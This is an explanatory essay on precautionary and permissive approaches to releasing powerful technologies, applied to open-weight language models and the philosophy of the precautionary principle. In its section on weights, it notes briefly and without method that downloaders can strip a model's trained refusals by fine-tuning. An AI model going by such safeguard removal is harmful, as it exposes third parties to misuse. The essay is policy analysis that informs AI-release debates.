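# Precautionary and permissive approaches to releasing powerful technologies, and the case of open language models

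## What is decided when a powerful technology is released?

Developers release a technology when they make it, or the knowledge needed to build it, available to people outside their group. Most releases cause no controversy. But when a technology could do great good and great harm, and nobody yet knows how much of either to expect, people dispute whether its developers should wait for evidence that it is safe or go ahead until there is evidence that it does harm. Physicists, biologists and network engineers faced this choice in the twentieth century. Developers of large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, face it now, especially when they decide whether to let anyone download and keep a model.

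### Four decisions

Releasing a powerful technology usually involves four choices, which different people may make years apart: whether to develop the technology, whether to publish the knowledge behind it, whether to distribute the technology itself, and whether to allow a particular use of it.

Deciding not to develop a technology is the most thorough form of restraint, and it avoids the dangers but also gives up the benefits. Developing it in secret is not quite as safe, because secrets can leak. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, that the most capable AI models are attractive targets for thieves, although as of December 2025 they knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft.

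Publishing knowledge and distributing the product lower different barriers. The code release for *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a research project on how such models learn, includes 16 trained models for download. For a further 48 training runs, it includes the recipes and results but not the models, so anyone who wants those models must repeat the training. Following a recipe takes money, equipment and skill, most of which are unnecessary for someone who receives the finished product. Developers can also take the steps one at a time. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the files for download on 27 July (Sharma, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, 2026).

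Permission to use a technology is separate from permission to obtain it. A country can let anyone buy a drone and still forbid flights near airports. Such rules work best when the authorities can find whoever breaks them and a single breach does limited damage.

In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) describes the current policy fight as less about what AI can do than about who may build, copy and distribute it, and who decides when those activities become a security threat. An argument about one of these powers may not apply to another. For example, someone can consistently support research on a dangerous virus and oppose publishing its genetic sequence. In practice, though, a rule about one decision can settle another. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have placed continuing safety duties on AI developers. According to Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma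 (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, no developer could have met those duties for a leading model after letting the public download it. On their reading, the bill would have effectively banned the distribution of such models, although it contained no explicit ban.

### Dual use, third parties and releases that cannot be undone

A technology is dual-use if it serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. Software that finds security flaws in code, for example, can help a hospital's engineers repair weaknesses and help a criminal break in. The two uses differ in the user's intention, so a developer can rarely remove the harmful one without damaging the beneficial one. Whether wider access helps attackers or defenders more (the offence-defence balance) varies by field and can change as the technology improves.

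If the criminal succeeds, much of the harm falls on the patients, who neither used the software nor agreed to the risk. A mountaineer who accepts a danger can fairly object to paternalism, that is, to someone forbidding the climb for the mountaineer's own good. That objection has much less force when the danger falls on people who had no say. But third parties also benefit, because the same patients are safer if the engineers find the flaw first. A restriction that keeps the software from the engineers therefore has victims too, though they are harder to identify.

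The four decisions also differ in how easily people can reverse them. A laboratory can halt a project, and a legislature can ban a use this year and permit it the next. Nobody can recall a method that thousands of people have read, or a file that thousands have copied. A developer who holds back today can still release next month, although any good the technology would have done in that month is lost.

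### Language models and their weights

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from enormous amounts of text and uses them to produce new text, including answers, translations and working code. Engineers build a network of simple connected units and train it on examples, rather than writing out its behaviour as instructions. Whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections. The weights are the numbers that record those strengths when training ends. The larger version of Apertus, a Swiss public model, has about 70 billion weights.

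Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Once training is over, the model's weights are a set of files that can be copied for almost nothing.

Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, which changes its weights. They also run it inside a service that filters inputs and outputs, monitors how customers use it, and bans accounts. (GPT-5 is a model, for example, and ChatGPT is the service around it.) A person who downloads the weights gets the trained refusals but not the service, and can weaken or remove the refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens a model's safeguards by accident.

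### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service that its developer controls. They can see its answers but not its inner workings. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model, but only on the developer's machines and under its terms. This control lets the developer observe how people use the model, correct a fault for every user at once, and switch the model off.

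Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Researchers can examine its internal workings, a hospital can run it without sending patient records to another company, and speakers of a language that large companies neglect can adapt it to their needs. However, the developer cannot see how people use it or make them install a correction. Tse and colleagues call such releases "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back. Websites that host the files can remove them, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant obstacle to casual misusers, though not to a determined person who can find a copy elsewhere.

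Developers and journalists often describe these models as open source, usually incorrectly. The Open Source Initiative has long set the standard for open-source software. Its *Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires a developer to provide the weights, the training data, and the code that prepared the data and trained the model, all on terms that leave people free to use, study, modify and share the system. Where the law forbids sharing some of the data, as with medical records, a detailed description is enough. When volunteers tested models against the definition, Pythia and OLMo, both from non-profit research groups, met it, but Meta's Llama 2 and xAI's Grok did not. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the information about data that the definition requires.

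Some language models are fully open. Xu, Turki and colleagues (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026) released the weights, data, code and training recipes of their Swiss model so that outsiders can retrace how they made it. They acknowledge that fully open models are still less capable than open-weight ones.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model | Open-source model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can a user inspect? | Its answers | The weights, usually without the training data or code | The weights, the code, and the data or a detailed account of it |
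| Can a user modify it? | Only as far as the service allows | Yes, including its safeguards | Yes, and can also rebuild it, given enough computing power |
| Can the developer monitor use? | Yes | Not of downloaded copies | Not of downloaded copies |
| Can the developer withdraw it? | Yes | Not once others hold copies | Not once others hold copies |

The difference between the last two columns matters a great deal to a scientist who wants to know why a model behaves as it does, but it hardly affects the developer's control over misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run a model and strip its safeguards. This is why the policy debate has focused on weights. Nobel and colleagues think it focuses on them too much. They argue that an AI system has many components, each of which can be more or less open, with its own benefits and costs, and that a debate about "open" against "closed" makes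 outright prohibition look like a natural option, which it never was for open-source software as a whole. The point about components is sound, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) had already distinguished six levels of access between fully closed and fully open. Still, publishing the weights is the step on that scale that the developer cannot undo.

### Two meanings of "open access"

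When people call for open access to AI, they may mean that everyone should be able to use a good model cheaply, or that everyone should be able to download the weights. These can come apart completely. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, separate release, which makes a component available, from access, which depends on whether people have the means to use it. Most popular models, closed ones included, were free for limited use through a website. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, was free to download, but running it at home took at least eight specialised chips, at a total of about $200,000 before the cost of the servers. A student with a telephone had better access to the closed models. (The contrast is weaker for small open-weight models, some of which run on a personal computer, and companies also rent out the use of large ones.)

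Only some arguments for wider access to language models are reasons to publish their weights. The argument that a poor student deserves a good tutor supports cheap service, which a closed model can provide. Privacy, independence from a foreign supplier and research on a model's internal workings are reasons to publish weights, because a free chatbot serves these needs poorly or not at all.

Hosted services and published weights also carry different risks. A cheap, easy-to-use service gives many more people access to a model, including malicious people with little technical skill, but its operator can watch for abuse and block accounts. Published weights can be run without an operator monitoring their use. Tse and colleagues expect the danger from the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because serving and modifying such a model takes expertise and a great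 deal of computing power. The ability to remove safeguards from downloaded weights is therefore not an argument against offering a free chatbot.

### Two default rules for the same evidence

Developers usually have to decide whether to release a new technology while the evidence about it is incomplete. Much then depends on whether the burden of proof, the duty to supply evidence, falls on those who want to release the technology or those who want to restrict it.

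The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require people to act against a serious possible harm before scientists have established it. The permissive approach, also called permissionless innovation, allows people to release and use a new technology until someone shows, or produces strong evidence, that it does harm.

In 2025, several AI companies tested new models before release and, as Bengio and colleagues report, could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons, though the tests did not show that they would. Suppose that a company with such a result wants to publish the weights. A strict precautionary rule would require it to wait, because the harm would be grave and the company has not shown that the model is safe. The permissive rule would let it go ahead, because nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.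 Both sides can accept every test result and still disagree, and more testing will end the disagreement only if it clearly shows that the model is safe or that it is dangerous.

The companies released the models with additional safeguards. This middle course is much easier with a closed model, because its developer can keep the safeguards in place and strengthen them later. A company that publishes weights has to decide more before release.

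The question of release cannot be put off for long, because open-weight models are close behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the gap between the best model of each kind at about three months on 3 December 2026. If a company offers a dangerous ability only through its own service, that restriction may work only until an open-weight developer catches up and releases a model with the same ability. Governments and companies are already arguing over whether the law should leave that decision to developers. In July, an industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), compared open weights to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. Washington debated a ban on open models that summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

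## What does the precautionary principle say, and does it survive its critics?

Treaties and international declarations contain at least 14 different wordings of the precautionary principle. Some only stop a government from using scientific doubt as an excuse for doing nothing. Others would halt an activity until the people behind it show that it is safe. Critics tend to attack the demanding wordings and defenders tend to fall back on the mild ones, so it is hard to judge an argument about the principle without knowing which wording it is about.

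### From German forests to European law

The idea entered law in West Germany in the 1970s, when forests were dying and pollution was spoiling the seas. Lawmakers banned substances they suspected of doing the damage, although the evidence was inconclusive. They called the policy the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, from a word for foresight or provision, and English writers later translated it as "precautionary principle". The countries around the North Sea adopted a version in 1987 to guide their control of pollutants. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) describes this as the principle's first major appearance in an international treaty.

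Supporters of the precautionary principle had in mind real failures such as the handling of asbestos. Regulators had long disregarded its danger because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that by the time scientists had the proof, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

Governments adopted the best-known wording of the precautionary principle at the 1992 United Nations environment conference in Rio de Janeiro. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, a country facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out one reason for delay but requires little else. Turner and Hartzell observe that a government can comply fully while taking no precautions, as long as it gives some reason other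 than uncertainty.

In January 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and wrote a more demanding version of the principle. They said that people should take precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established how it causes the harm, and that the activity's proponent should bear the burden of proof. They also wanted affected people to take part in the decision, and officials to examine the alternatives, including doing without the activity.

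The European Union had meanwhile written the principle into its treaties, but only for environmental policy and without defining it. In February 2000 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a communication on how to use it. Officials may invoke the principle when a preliminary scientific evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern that effects on the environment or on the health of people, animals or plants may be inconsistent with the level of protection the EU has chosen. They must also examine the costs and benefits of acting. European courts have since applied the principle well outside environmental law. American negotiators have preferred the term precautionary "approach", because a court can enforce a legal principle.

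### Damage, knowledge and remedy

The philosopher Neil Manson argued in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002) that all wordings of the principle share one structure. Each has a damage condition, which specifies the harm that matters, and a knowledge condition, which specifies how much people must know about the link between the activity and that harm. If both conditions hold, the principle prescribes a remedy, ranging from research on alternatives to a complete ban.

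The table sets out three official or semi-official wordings in this way, followed by two that critics constructed in order to attack them, one by Manson and one by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

| Version | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | There is a threat, without full scientific certainty | Do not use the uncertainty to postpone cost-effective measures |
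| European Commission, 2000 | Harm to health or the environment beyond the EU's chosen level of protection | A preliminary evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern | Measures chosen with an eye to costs and benefits |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Any harm to health or the environment | There is a threat, though some causes and effects are not established | Take precautions, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
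| Sunstein's "strong" principle | Any risk to health, safety or the environment | The risk is possible, even if the evidence is speculative | Regulate, even at high cost |
| Manson's "catastrophe principle" | A catastrophe | The catastrophe is merely possible | Take the precaution |

A version of the precautionary principle is stronger if it counts smaller harms, accepts weaker evidence or prescribes a harsher remedy. These can vary separately. For example, a rule that called for more research at the faintest suspicion of danger would accept very weak evidence but prescribe only a mild remedy, and few people would object to it.

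For a company with something to release, the versions of the principle differ most in who bears the burden of proof. Mild versions leave it with those who want a restriction, while the Wingspread Statement moves it to the company. Critics often take this to mean that the company must prove absolute safety, which nobody can do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders mean only that the company must show safety up to some agreed threshold, just as opponents would otherwise have to show harm up to some threshold. A company that must demonstrate safety also has a reason to run tests, while one whose product is presumed safe may prefer not to. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri has proposed splitting the burden, so that opponents must bring some evidence of serious harm and proponents must then supply information about the activity.

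Turner and Hartzell complain that Wingspread leaves important details open, including who must take the precautions and who must pay for them. A "precautionary measure" could mean abstaining from the activity, making an accident less likely, limiting the damage or arranging in advance to repair it. Protecting health can also conflict with protecting the environment, as in the dispute over genetically modified crops. Turner and Hartzell tried several repairs and concluded that making the principle more precise always made it less plausible. They are right about Wingspread, but a vague principle can still be usable. Courts apply the equally vague idea of reasonable care by filling in the details case by case.

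### The least bad worst case

Some philosophers have tried to replace the principle's vague wordings with an exact rule. The one they favour most is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It is meant for decisions in which nobody knows how likely the outcomes are.

Without restrictions, maximin is far too cautious. Suppose that one option yields 7 in good conditions and 6 in bad ones, and another yields 15 and 5. Maximin selects the first because its worst result, 6, is better than 5. If good conditions had a 99% chance, the second option would be worth 14.9 on average and the first about 7, so maximin would give up about half the expected benefit to avoid a 1% chance of ending up with 5 instead of 6.

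Even when the chances are unknown, some other decision rules are arguably as careful as maximin. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of a dying lake that iron acetate might save, though adding it would harm the land animals that drink there. On one theory the iron saves the lake, on another the lake recovers with or without the iron, and on a third it dies either way. Hansson scores the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5.

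| | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Under maximin, the better choice is to do nothing, since its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding the iron. Minimax regret compares options by how far each could fall short of the best choice under each theory. Under this rule, adding the iron is better, because its largest shortfall is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing. Hansson regards maximin as the precautionary rule, since adding iron could make things worse. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret, which gives weight to benefits that people forgo. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, concludes that the precautionary principle cannot be identical to both rules, because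 they contradict each other.

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate ethics, defended maximin in 2006 by restricting it. He borrowed his conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice:

- Decision-makers have no reliable way to estimate the likelihoods.
- They care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have outcomes they cannot accept.
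- The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

The case for maximin is strong when all four conditions hold, because nobody can calculate an average, the cautious option gives up little that anyone values, and the alternative could have an intolerable outcome. Gardiner adds that the restricted rule fits cases where people already agree on precaution, such as buying insurance. On climate change, he thinks people disagree about whether the conditions hold rather than about the rule. For example, they disagree about which outcomes are unacceptable.

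Steel objects that the conditions make the decision too easy. Rules that disagree elsewhere, as maximin and minimax regret do over the lake, agree in Gardiner's cases, so these cases don't show which rule to follow when the conditions fail. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also disputes that Gardiner's rule fits intuition, and argues that a handful of precautions from navigation match people's judgments better. Greg Bognar thinks the rule is redundant, because treating all the outcomes as equally likely and maximising the average result gives the same answers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that treating unknown chances as equal creates an illusion of control.

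Gardiner's argument shows that precaution is sometimes rational without proof of harm. But his second condition requires that people care little about the possible gains, and they usually do care about what a powerful technology could give them. The releases that people argue about, such as a new source of energy or a new class of medicines, would fail this condition.

### Small risks of ruin, many times over

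Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, published a different defence of the principle with Rupert Read and three others in 2014. Their argument starts from harms they call ruin, such as extinction, which are irreversible and which no later gain can make up for. People face such risks repeatedly, because they keep building and releasing things for as long as they survive. If each release carries some fixed chance of ruin, however small, the chance that ruin eventually happens approaches certainty. A society that accepts each small risk because the benefits look larger is therefore following a policy that ends in ruin, so they conclude that cost-benefit analysis is the wrong method for risks of this kind.

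They do not extend this to ordinary dangers. A car crash is terrible for the people in it, but it does not spread, and insurers can learn from thousands of crashes. As LSE's *Risky Business* summarises their view, precaution should settle an issue only when the potential harm is systemic and could end in total and irreversible ruin.

Suppose that each release of some technology carries a 0.1% chance of irrecoverable disaster. The chance of coming through one release is 0.999, and the chance of coming through 1,000 is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, which is about 0.37. The chance of disaster somewhere in the series is therefore

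1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

After 100 releases it is under 10%, and after 5,000 it is more than 99%.

This multiplication assumes that the releases are independent, so that the result of one carries no information about the others. The total depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose instead that experts see a 90% chance that releases of this kind are harmless and a 10% chance that each of them carries a 1% risk. Any single release still has a 0.1% chance of disaster, but the total over 1,000 releases is only about 10%, because there is a 90% chance that none of them is dangerous. People would also learn from the results. After 500 safe releases, the chance that releases of this kind are dangerous would have fallen from 10% to less than 0.1%.

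Dependence between releases can also increase the total risk, for instance if each release makes the next one more hazardous. If each release, considered on its own, has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk over 1,000 releases could be anywhere from 0.1%, if either all of them cause disasters or none do, to 100%, if exactly one is certain to cause a disaster. The 63% figure is therefore an illustration, not a forecast. But it shows why a regulator who approves releases one at a time, finding each risk tolerable, may be accepting a total risk that nobody would have approved.

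However, the argument assumes that withholding a technology is safe. If withholding it also carries some chance of ruin, perhaps because people would then lack a defence against a pandemic, that risk accumulates over the years in the same way.

### Paralysis and imaginary catastrophes

Sunstein turned this gap into a general objection. Every course of action, including regulation, carries some possible risk to health, safety or the environment. A principle that forbids taking any such risk forbids both the activity and the measures against it, so it gives no guidance. Surgeons, for example, may give patients antibiotics as a precaution against infection, but heavy use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. A strong precautionary principle would both require and forbid the prescription. Sunstein thinks people overlook the contradiction because they focus on one danger at a time.

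The economist Alan Randall calls this criticism a straw man. He argues that most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. This is a fair defence of the Rio version but a weaker one of the Wingspread version, which applies to any harm at all.

Defenders have tried several other repairs, and Steel argues that most of them fail. One is to ignore any risk for which the evidence falls below a fixed minimum, but the contradiction returns once the evidence of harm from the precaution also passes that minimum. Another is to judge a precaution only against the danger that prompted it, so that antibiotics count as a precaution against infection and resistance is ignored. But a hospital has no good reason to ignore resistance when setting policy. A third appeals to the common belief that doing harm is worse than failing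 to prevent it. This does not help a regulator, because issuing a regulation is also an act and can itself do harm.

Manson objects that if the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to require a precaution, the same reasoning can count against the precaution, since someone can always imagine it causing a catastrophe too. He compares the reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. The wager faces the same objection, because there might instead be a god who punishes people for believing out of fear.

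A minimum standard of evidence helps here. The philosopher David Resnik would count only plausible threats, those supported by scientific arguments such as a mechanism that fits existing knowledge or a precedent in a similar case. A plausible threat need not be probable. Turner and Hartzell warn that if the standard is too high, a principle meant for uncertain cases would never apply to them. A plausibility standard excludes the vengeful god, but it does not resolve the problem of the antibiotics, where both dangers are real.

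### Steel's test of consistency

Steel thinks Sunstein's objection and the charge of triviality form a dilemma: weak versions of the principle state what every reasonable person already accepts, and strong versions contradict themselves. He answers by treating the principle as a procedure for building a suitable rule in each case.

Steel begins by requiring decision-makers to avoid any method that uncertainty can paralyse, because uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of a serious threat. They then specify the damage condition, the knowledge condition and the remedy for the case. The remedy must be proportionate, which Steel defines as consistent and efficient. Consistency means that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that decision-makers should choose the least costly of the consistent precautions.

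The antibiotics example shows how this works. The version "if there is some scientific evidence that a practice could cause serious harm, stop it" condemns operating without antibiotics, because of infection, and giving them to everybody, because of resistance. If surgeons instead gave them only for operations with a high risk of infection, and there was no evidence of serious harm from this limited use, the same version would recommend the limited policy without condemning it. If several limited policies met this standard, the hospital would adopt the cheapest.

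Steel also gives an order for making these choices. Decision-makers first set a safety target and count failure to meet it as the harm. They then adopt the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives a consistent answer. This consistency requirement can rule out aggressive precautions as well as reckless activities. Steel applies it to preventive war, arguing that the precautionary principle cannot justify the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 if no version of the principle can consistently recommend it.

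He also answers the charge of triviality. Cost-benefit analysis, at least in its usual form, needs numerical probabilities, so his requirement on methods rules it out where none exist. And not everybody already complies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites many historical cases in which people had some evidence of harm but argued against regulation because the link was not yet beyond dispute.

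This is the most convincing reply to Sunstein, but it has two limitations. Someone still has to choose the safety target, because the procedure does not determine it. And when acting and abstaining could both plausibly lead to catastrophe, and the evidence for each is equally good, every version of the principle may fail the test. The principle then gives no guidance, which is better than contradictory guidance, but the decision has to be made on other grounds.

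### Peterson's theorem

Martin Peterson, another philosopher, made a more technical attack. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argues that no version can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes. He proved two theorems to this effect. The more powerful one shows that four conditions cannot all be true together:

- Precaution: if one option is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, choose the other, provided that the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
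- The Archimedean condition: if a good outcome becomes less likely and a less good one more likely, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
- Dominance: if one option does at least as well as another whatever happens, do not prefer the other.
- Total order: the decision-maker can rank any two options, and the rankings are transitive, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

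The Archimedean condition is easiest to see with numbers, although Peterson's proof requires only judgments about which outcomes are more likely than others. Suppose that outcomes worth +10, +5, −5 and −10 each have a 25% chance. Moving ten percentage points of probability from +10 to +5 makes the gamble worse, and moving ten points from −10 to −5 restores its value. Peterson considers the last three conditions reasonable and concludes that we must reject the precautionary principle.

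Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, replies that the theorem requires a list of possible outcomes, which did not exist in some of the most important cases. For example, the people who introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants did not consider the ozone layer. He also rejects the Archimedean condition because it assumes that ordinary benefits can make up for any bad outcome, while people who believe in precaution think some outcomes are too bad for that.

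His remaining reply is a counterexample to Peterson's statement of precaution, which is based only on the most likely fatal outcome of each option. A nuclear plant is leaking, and a repair team can try one of two methods. Suppose, for illustration, that method Y kills the team in one situation, which has a 10% chance, while method X kills it in ten different situations, each with a chance of about 4%. Y is safer, because its total risk is 10% and X's is about 40%. But under Peterson's condition we would choose X, because we would compare Y's 10% with only a single 4%.

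The counterexample succeeds against Peterson's wording, but a better wording avoids it. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2024) proves a more general theorem by counting together all the situations in which an option ends in catastrophe. The proof does not require dominance, a complete ranking, or the assumption that catastrophes and ordinary benefits are comparable. Suppose two options, X and Y, have the same possible outcomes, exactly one of which is a catastrophe. Suppose also that Y is sufficiently more likely than X to end in catastrophe, but is still an acceptable choice. The precautionary condition implies that Y is unacceptable, which is a contradiction. So nobody can consistently hold the condition without exception and also believe that even one such pair exists.

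Put this way, the theorem is more a choice for the principle's defenders than a refutation. They can insist that no benefit ever justifies a substantial rise in the likelihood of catastrophe, or, if they find that too extreme, they must allow exceptions. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) shows that the two natural kinds of exception cause problems of their own.

A regulator could overlook small differences in risk. In a series of options, each slightly riskier and more beneficial than the one before, every step would then look like an improvement. But the last option is so much riskier than the first that the principle rules it out, so the regulator's preferences are no longer transitive. The regulator could instead ignore any risk below a threshold. Stefánsson proves that regulators who do this cannot safely judge policies one at a time and would have to assess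 every policy they will ever consider together. For example, a regulator who ignored risks of 0.1% or less and judged the thousand releases one at a time would approve them all. According to Stefánsson, Steel takes the results to show which standard principles defenders of precaution must give up.

Stewart suggests keeping some of both kinds of reasoning by applying them in turn. Decision-makers first keep only the options that have the highest average value under at least one credible estimate of the probabilities. From those, they choose the option whose lowest average value is highest. Suppose that a release would bring a benefit of 10, that a disaster would do harm of 1,000, and that credible estimates of its likelihood run from 0.1% to 2%. Releasing is worth about +9 under the lowest estimate and −10 under the highest, while withholding is worth 0. Each option is best under some estimate,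 so both remain, and decision-makers would withhold because 0 is better than −10. If further tests brought the highest estimate down to 0.5%, releasing would be worth about +5 even under that estimate, so withholding would be discarded and they would release.

This works only if people can put a number on how bad the disaster would be. For outcomes that people would not accept in exchange for any benefit, the philosopher Paul Bartha and his colleagues would avoid catastrophe first and pursue benefits second. In *Philosophical Foundations for Worst-Case Arguments* (2023), Lara Buchak questions whether uncertainty is the right foundation for precaution, arguing that people may reasonably give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the exact odds.

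### False alarms

Even if the precautionary principle is coherent, critics charge that it does harm in practice by leading governments to spend money on trivial risks and hold back inventions that would have made people safer. Supporters of a rival "proactionary principle" build their case on such losses. Scientists usually guard most carefully against false alarms (false positives), because they do not want errors to enter the body of knowledge. Regulators are often more concerned with avoiding missed dangers (false negatives). For example, toxicologists set a safe dose for humans by dividing the dose that proved acceptable in animals, usually by 100.

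If governments often took precautions against harmless things, there should be many examples. For a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner collected 88 alleged false positives and judged four to be genuine: the American vaccination campaign of 1976 against a swine flu pandemic that never came, the restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, the restrictions on food irradiation, and the alarm over a maize blight in the southern United States. Most of the others involved real risks, unsettled scientific questions, or warnings that no government had acted on.

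Steel's own review of alleged overreactions supports the same conclusion, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Often there had been no regulation, and where there had been, it was mostly limited and easy to reverse. The American response to saccharin, for example, included a warning label. Steel argues from this record that governments have repeatedly acted too late on early warnings and seldom too soon. He concludes that they should correct for delay, because people who keep making the same kind of serious error should look for a corrective. He thinks governments err toward delay because the gains from a hazardous activity tend to come soon and go to an influential party, while the harm is uncertain or far away.

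The count of four is good evidence that precautionary governments do not habitually ban harmless products, but much weaker evidence that precaution does little harm. The 88 cases were alarms that people had noticed and complained about. A useful drug that reached patients five years late would not appear among them if it had real side effects, and nobody can list the inventions that people abandoned because approval looked too expensive. Four out of 88 is also a share of accusations, so it does not measure how often precautionary rules in general turn out to be unnecessary.

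The damage from a false alarm depends on the remedy. In the same volume, the European Environment Agency discusses using different strengths of evidence for different purposes. A government can reasonably ask for less proof before it requires a label than before it bans a product, because a mistaken label does little damage and is easy to remove.

### A version that holds up

The version that best withstands the objections is close to Steel's. If there is a scientifically plausible way for an activity to cause serious and irreversible harm, decision-makers should not treat uncertainty as a reason to do nothing. They should take the least burdensome precaution that meets their safety target, provided the same standard of harm and evidence would not also rule out that precaution. When they face a series of similar risks, they should set one target for the whole series. Under this version, the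 argument from ruin applies only to harms that could spread without limit, and only after decision-makers have checked whether abstaining carries a comparable risk.

Arcuri's division of the burden of proof fits this version well. Critics of a release would first have to describe how it could cause harm and give some evidence for this. The developer would then have to supply test results, and could not simply reply that the harm was unproven. A release that cannot be undone would need more evidence than one that can, partly because waiting preserves the choice of whether to release.

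The version of the principle that survives its critics still requires judgment. Two honest committees could set different safety targets, or disagree about whether a mechanism is plausible, and reach opposite decisions. But the principle can still distinguish between cases. For the AI companies that could not rule out their models helping with biological weapons, filters and monitoring might be enough as long as the model stays on the company's own service. A company that plans to publish the weights would need a safeguard that still works after download, or would have to show that withholding the weights carries a comparable danger.

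## What is the case for permitting release by default?

The main argument for permitting release by default is that it may make society safer. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky held that people become safer by taking risks and learning from the results, so a society that waits for proof of safety may end up in more danger.

### Safety through trial and error

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. Within days Wildavsky (1979) attacked the idea that nobody should try anything new without a guarantee against harm. *Trial Without Error*, his letter to the magazine *American Scientist*, argued that the steam engine would never have met that standard. First models are rarely reliable, and later ones improve because engineers learn from the failures.

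Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, from resilience, which means recovering from harm after it happens. According to Wildavsky and Wildavsky's *Risk and Safety*, anticipation works only if people know what harm to expect, how probable it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience takes resources that are useful in any emergency, such as wealth, knowledge and energy. A society that spends heavily on preventing imagined dangers has less left for real ones. *Risk and Safety* cites an estimate that, for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15% rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace.

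The philosopher Max More turned similar ideas into a rival to the precautionary principle. In *The Proactionary Principle*, More (2005) puts the burden of proof on those who propose restrictions. He asks them to count the opportunities a restriction would destroy, to treat natural risks as seriously as technological ones, and to set a date for reconsidering the decision.

Manne (2014), in *Permissionless innovation does not mean "no contracts required"*, credits the phrase "permissionless innovation" to the internet engineer Vint Cerf and says Cerf was thinking of private obstacles rather than government regulation. Adam Thierer, then at the free-market Mercatus Center, made the phrase a general rule for public policy in *Permissionless Innovation* (2016). He wanted to extend the freedom that internet companies had enjoyed to drones, driverless cars and medical devices.

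The case these writers make has five premises:

- Nobody can foresee most of a new technology's uses and benefits.
- People find and fix harms faster by using a technology than by studying it in advance.
- The benefits lost to a restriction are real harms, although the victims are hard to identify.
- Regulators get more blame for harms they allow than for benefits they block, so they restrict too much.
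- Remedies after the fact, such as lawsuits and bans on particular products, are usually enough.

### Unforeseen uses and unforeseen harms

Some drugs have had benefits that nobody predicted. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first American beta blocker, a type of heart drug, in 1968 for a limited set of conditions. Researchers later found that beta blockers could prevent second heart attacks. Even thalidomide, a tranquilliser that caused birth defects in about 10,000 babies, turned out to have a use. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, reports that British doctors were giving it to patients with a rare disease, including women who signed a statement that they knew the danger and did not intend to become pregnant.

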